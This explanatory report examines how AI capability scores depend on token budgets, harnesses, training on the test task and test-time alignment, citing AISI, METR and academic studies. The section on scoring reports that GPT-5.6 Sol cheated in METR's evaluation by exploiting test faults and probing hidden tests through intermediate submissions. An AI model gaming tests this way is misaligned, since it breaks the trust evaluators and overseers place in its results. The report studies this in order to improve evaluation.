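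The sizes of the gains on ARC-AGI-3 and Witness also can't be compared directly unless Witness uses a similar scoring formula. Opus 5 scored about 20 times as much as Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3, but that score depends on the square of efficiency. If both models had finished the same levels, a twentyfold difference would mean that Opus 4.8 needed about 4.5 times as many moves as Opus 5.

The game that Opus 5 played worse than its predecessor is weak evidence too. If a new model has an 80% chance of beating the old one on each game, its chance of losing at least one game in ten is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Ning's reading would be much stronger if Opus 5 lost repeatedly on games with unusual combinations and won on the others.

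If a model states the rules before its first move, that is better evidence of familiarity, because it hasn't yet learned anything from playing. It doesn't show where the familiarity came from. Base models are trained on a lot of text about puzzle games, and an experienced human player could make the same guess.

"Training on the genre" could also mean two things. A model might learn which mechanics such games tend to have, for example that pieces often move in mirror image, which helps only when those mechanics appear. Or it might learn how to approach an unknown game by trying each button, predicting the result and revising the rule when the prediction fails. A model that learned this from practice games would have learned to adapt, at least within games of this kind. Opus 5's gain across Witness as a whole is some evidence that it learned how to approach unknown games, and its poor result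 on the unusual game hints that some of the gain came from learning common mechanics.

The same uncertainty applies to Astra, whose developer had even more time to prepare for the format. Earlier OpenAI models had also played the semi-private games through OpenAI's own servers, which *ARC-AGI-3* says carries a small risk of data leakage. There is no sign that any leak affected the result.

Astra scored 99.9% when its reasoning was preserved between moves, but 62.7% at best when it had to rely on its own notes. This is some evidence that it wasn't simply recalling the games, because a model that recognised a game and already knew how to win shouldn't lose much by relying on notes. Some of the difference may come from losing track of long plans, which would happen even in a familiar game. But Astra seems to have worked out much of what it needed during play.

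The games are still a narrow kind of unfamiliar task. ARC Prize points out that each has a fixed goal and that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A player can therefore learn what a button does from one careful test, at least until a later level adds something new. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) adds that the scores don't show whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition of general intelligence, which concerns economically valuable work.

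## What adaptation at inference does to capability tests

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with one harness and 99.9% with another, using the same weights. A model's score can therefore rise without retraining, but when a model fails a capability test, people often conclude that it lacks the ability and will lack it until its developer retrains it.

That conclusion follows only if all of these are true:

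- The model failed because it couldn't do the task, and not because its training had never included questions in this format.
- A larger reasoning budget wouldn't have changed the result.
- The harness let the model keep and use what it found out along the way.
- The test gave the model as much feedback as it would get in ordinary use.

GPT-5.4 failed every Whitespace problem until it could run its programs freely, and then it solved them all. A tester who saw only the failures could easily have concluded that it couldn't program in the language.

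A high score can also be misleading if the model was trained on the kind of task being tested. Gemini 3's use of the ARC colour code raised this concern about the ARC grid puzzles.

### Success rises with the budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has studied the effect of token budgets mainly on computer-security tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests that allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones.

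The success rate $s$ rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget $B$:

$$s(B) \approx a + b\,\log_2 B$$

Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about the same number of points, $b$. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. A tester who stopped at 2 million tokens would report that the model nearly always fails. Gaining another 5.4 points beyond the 50-million-token result would need 100 million tokens.

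AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the same effect as a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At 80% reliability, the horizon of the leading models on security tasks was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is especially uncertain because it lies beyond the longest task in the set, which takes an expert 12 hours according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

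The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If horizons doubled every eight months with the smaller budget, they would double about every five months with the larger one.

Small token budgets affect long tasks the most. Across security and software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows as the time a person needs raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Under a fixed limit, an agent can make a full attempt at a short task but runs out of tokens on a long one. In one simulated exercise, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

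### Where a larger budget helps

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, compared inference budgets across other subjects. It tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with much larger budgets than usual. The harness summarised older material when the conversation grew long, and a model could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs the model was told whether each answer was right, and in the other half it was told only that the answer had been saved. The table combines both kinds of run and averages the gain over the six models.

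| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget in tokens | Largest budget tested | Gain beyond the usual budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Work on a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
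| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Budgets matter in programming despite the software results, which were measured against usual limits that are already high. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget 625 times the usual one made almost no difference. The gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because the test used only 12 of its problems. Each is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain amounts to about one and a half problems.

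AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its work, for instance by running code. Humanity's Last Exam is a partial exception, since the models improved without tools. But they gained 15.5 points when they were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they weren't, so much of the improvement depended on outside checking.

A budget curve also depends on what counts as success. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was right, even if it could not identify which one. This shows whether the model can reach a right answer, but a user who relies on its final answer may get a worse one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it.

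A larger token budget alone would probably not have prevented some of the failures. Of the FrontierMath runs with feedback, 65% ended with a right answer and 5% ran out of tokens. The other 30% ended because the model submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row, as judged by another language model, despite feedback each time that the answer was wrong. This is the kind of perseveration that the card-sorting tests measure.

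McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one, even though only one of the ten had to succeed. One explanation is that, during a long attempt, these models use what they find early on to do better later. Some problems may also take more work than a tenth of the budget allows.

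### Gains without retraining before reasoning models

The idea that a test can miss abilities in a finished model predates reasoning models. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared techniques such as prompting, tools and choosing among several answers. They asked how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute $C$ reaches a score with the technique that would otherwise take compute $C'$, then

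$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that could use a calculator and a search engine, outscored GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3's training had taken more than 20 times as much compute. On those benchmarks, the tools therefore helped at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Most of the techniques helped as much as a more than fivefold increase. Asking a model to reason step by step required no training and matched a more than ninefold increase on many benchmarks, but each answer took about ten times as much compute.

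Some of the techniques changed the weights, since "without expensive retraining" still allows a small amount of retraining. Toolformer's extra training cost about 0.1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues also took their data from other papers, and each figure applies to particular benchmarks. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, so the 2023 gains are not valid multipliers for today's scores. The study is still useful as early evidence that a model's score on release day may underestimate what people can soon do with it.

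*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about knowledge. Models in the study could look up passages from standard pretraining datasets while they answered. This improved their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, by about as much as using five times the training compute. A model may therefore fail a question even if the relevant text was in its training data, and answer it correctly once the harness supplies the passage.

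### Training on the test task

Inflated scores are harder to detect because outsiders usually can't see the training data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied what happens when developers use their knowledge of a test during training, for example by adding multiple-choice questions to the training text. Researchers agree that training on the test's own questions is wrong, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable or at least unavoidable. They show, however, that it can make model comparisons very misleading.

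They tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and compared models from before and after November 2023. To separate the effect of newer training practices from that of more compute, they fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c) + \theta N + r$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is training compute, $c$ is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same compute. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

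The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models' advantage was about half a point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant. The older models had improved much more, presumably because the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

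Another experiment helps explain the advantage on MMLU. HellaSwag tests common sense, and ARC Challenge contains school science questions (it is unrelated to ARC Prize's puzzles). Testers usually score both by finding the answer text to which the model assigns the highest probability, and newer models did no better than older ones under this method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead listed the same answers as options and asked the model to pick one, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Memorised answers can't easily explain a lead that appears only when the format changes, so the newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice tests.

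The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems may well teach mathematics in addition to the format, so giving models equal training could remove a real difference in ability. The adjusted score measures how good a model becomes after this training rather than what it can do as released. That is useful for someone choosing a base model to develop further.

Developers can also match training to tests from the start. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that choosing pretraining text to resemble a group of benchmarks achieved the same results as existing selection methods with about 36% to 56% of the compute. Targeting a single benchmark often lowered performance on others. Training that produces a high score on one test can therefore weaken abilities that the test doesn't measure.

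### Aligning every model to the test first

Giving every model the same preparation requires suitable training data, which many tests lack. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, propose using the test's own questions, mostly without the answers. Their method has three steps:

1. The model trains by reinforcement learning on one example with a known answer, which teaches it the format of the task.
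2. The model writes 32 answers to each test question. The most common answer counts as correct, whether or not it is, and training rewards every answer that agrees with it.
3. The tester scores the model after this training.

Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, and to versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points, but the gap almost disappeared after every model went through the procedure.

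The results for a version of Llama-3.2-3B show both kinds of error. On MATH500, the base model scored 0.6% and a version trained with reinforcement learning scored 50.0%. After alignment, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%. The original test greatly understated what the base model could do, and so overstated how much reasoning ability reinforcement learning had added.

Rewarding agreement with the most common answer can't give a model mathematical knowledge it lacks, as Setlur and Kumar pointed out about similar rewards, so the base models must already have had much of the necessary ability. This fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning mainly made existing solutions more likely. They also found that distillation widened the range of problems a model could solve, which is consistent with models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 keeping their lead after alignment.

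However, the comparison has several weaknesses. The scores before alignment came from the original papers, which used their own settings, while the scores after alignment were limited to 3,072 tokens per answer. This limit could hold back models trained to write long chains of thought. The models were also small, and Qwen2.5-Math had already been trained heavily on mathematics. Most importantly, the aligned base model had also been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so the gap may have closed partly because both models had now received similar training.

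Overfitting to the test questions seems less serious. Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500, and accuracy was nearly the same on that half as on the other.

The method also raised scores on a medical test where the model has to diagnose patients from their records. MedGemma-3-4B, a small medical model, went from 69.4% to 86%, and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights did about as well as human doctors. But the models received all the information at once. Wang and Heckel didn't test the version closer to adaptation as defined here, in which a model has to ask for examinations and lab results.

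For a small model on GSM8K, alignment took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning on separate data. Outsiders can use alignment only on models whose weights they can change. Because it changes the weights, it can't show whether the original model could have worked out the format itself during an attempt.

In one experiment, the training rewarded agreement among the model's answers rather than the intended skill. When Wang and Heckel left out the initial example on the medical test, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. The 32 answers to each question agreed almost perfectly and so earned the reward, but only 25% were correct.

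### When a model adapts to the scoring

Reasoning models can exploit a scoring rule without any change to their weights. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness (METR, 2026). METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test or used a method the task prohibited. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

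The estimated horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon at 50% reliability | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much partly because the model solved most of the tasks, so the point at which it would fail half the time lies near or beyond the longest ones. A simplified formula shows the effect. Let $h$ be the horizon and suppose that the model completes a task of length $t$ with probability

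$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+t/h}, \quad \text{so} \quad h = t\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose a model makes 30 attempts at eight-hour tasks, with 15 honest successes, 3 honest failures and 12 cases of cheating. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 50% and the horizon is 8 hours. If we leave out the cases of cheating, the rate is 15 out of 18, or 83%, and the horizon is 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 90% and the horizon is 72 hours. METR fits its curve to tasks of many lengths, but small changes in a high success rate can still change the horizon by a similarly large amount.

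None of the three treatments is satisfactory. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting cheating as success gives the same credit for finding a fault in the test as for doing the work. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of its estimates a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

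The choice also affects comparisons with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR considers 270 hours far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably.

Some of this cheating fits the definition of adaptation except for its goal. The model learned how the test worked from feedback on an attempt and then changed what it did, much as it would in a game without instructions. A test designed to reward adaptation may therefore reward this cheating too, unless the designers prevent it or detect it afterwards. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't depend on the weights alone.

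### Private tasks and repeated testing

Private tasks that differ from the public ones, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, prevent memorisation but not practice on the same genre of task. Outsiders can't check private tasks for mistakes, and tasks very unlike the public ones may be harder.

Private test sets also become less reliable when developers query them repeatedly. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that information about the test can then reach a model through the evaluator. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a model, and chance alone moves each score with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest-scoring version will score about 3.7 points above its true level. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, the result is inflated even though no test question has leaked. Limiting submissions reduces this problem, and writing new tasks for the final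 test removes it but takes extra work.

### Budget curves and several harnesses

A curve of success against budget shows whether performance was still rising when the test ended. In the tests that AISI described in March 2026, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The security comparison by McFadyen and colleagues gave ten models five attempts at each of 71 tasks. At $10 per attempt, that would cost about $35,500, not including any further harnesses.

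Irregular, which worked with AISI on these tests, suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose attempts on a low budget cost $2 on average and succeed 5% of the time, so each success costs $40. On a medium budget, attempts cost $6 and succeed 30% of the time, so each success costs $20. On a high budget, they cost $14 and succeed 35% of the time, which brings the cost per success back to $40. The medium budget is the best value, but it misses some tasks that the model can do on the high budget, so measuring the most a model can do still requires the high one.

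Testing with several harnesses, as ARC Prize did for Astra, shows how much of a score comes from the surrounding software, but each additional harness requires more runs. McFadyen and colleagues used only one simple harness and acknowledge that better ones might change their results.

### Learning curves within a task

A learning curve can separate a model that adapts from one that was already good at the task, which none of these measures can do. The tester gives the model a series of items in random order, all following the same unfamiliar rules, and keeps earlier items and their results in the model's input. One model might solve 20% of the first items and 80% of the last, while another solves 50% throughout. The two could have the same average, but only the first improved with experience.

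To check whether the improvement comes from experience, the tester can repeat the later items with the history removed. If the first model drops back to 20%, it was using what it had learned. If it still solves 80%, the later items were probably easier. This design needs many items with the same hidden rules, which take more work to write than unrelated questions. A flat curve can also mean that the model worked out the rules on the first item, so the tester needs to look at improvement within items too.

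### Retests after release

Test results can go out of date quickly because developers revise their models and users find better harnesses. After its first tests of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a later version, which was the first model to complete both of AISI's long simulated exercises. It completed one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10.

Regular retests cost money, and repeated use makes private tasks less useful for testing. Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer" to allow for improvements that no one has discovered yet. Protective measures would begin below the capability level considered dangerous. The size of the buffer is hard to choose, because a small one may not cover the gains from a better harness, and a large one may restrict models that pose little danger.

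### What current evaluation policies ask for

AISI says it now evaluates leading models at several token budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports how their reliability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve change with the budget. It is also trying to define a minimum informative budget for each test by checking whether more tokens still let a model solve additional tasks. Another aim is to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones.

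AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens to track progress over time, although it knows that this understates what models can do. Without the limit, the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. A fixed budget is reasonable for this purpose, as long as nobody takes the result as the most a model can do. But the trend is steeper at 50 million tokens, so the measured rate of progress also depends on the limit.

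These practices apply to AISI's own tests, and developers don't have to follow them. AISI has asked evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, but said in March 2026 that only some organisations did so.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but it couldn't base that judgement on its time-horizon estimates. It relied instead on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

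A capability threshold is hard to apply if it doesn't specify the test conditions. If a rule took effect when a model succeeded at 20% of certain tasks, the model in AISI's example would score below the threshold with 2 million tokens and above it with 50 million.
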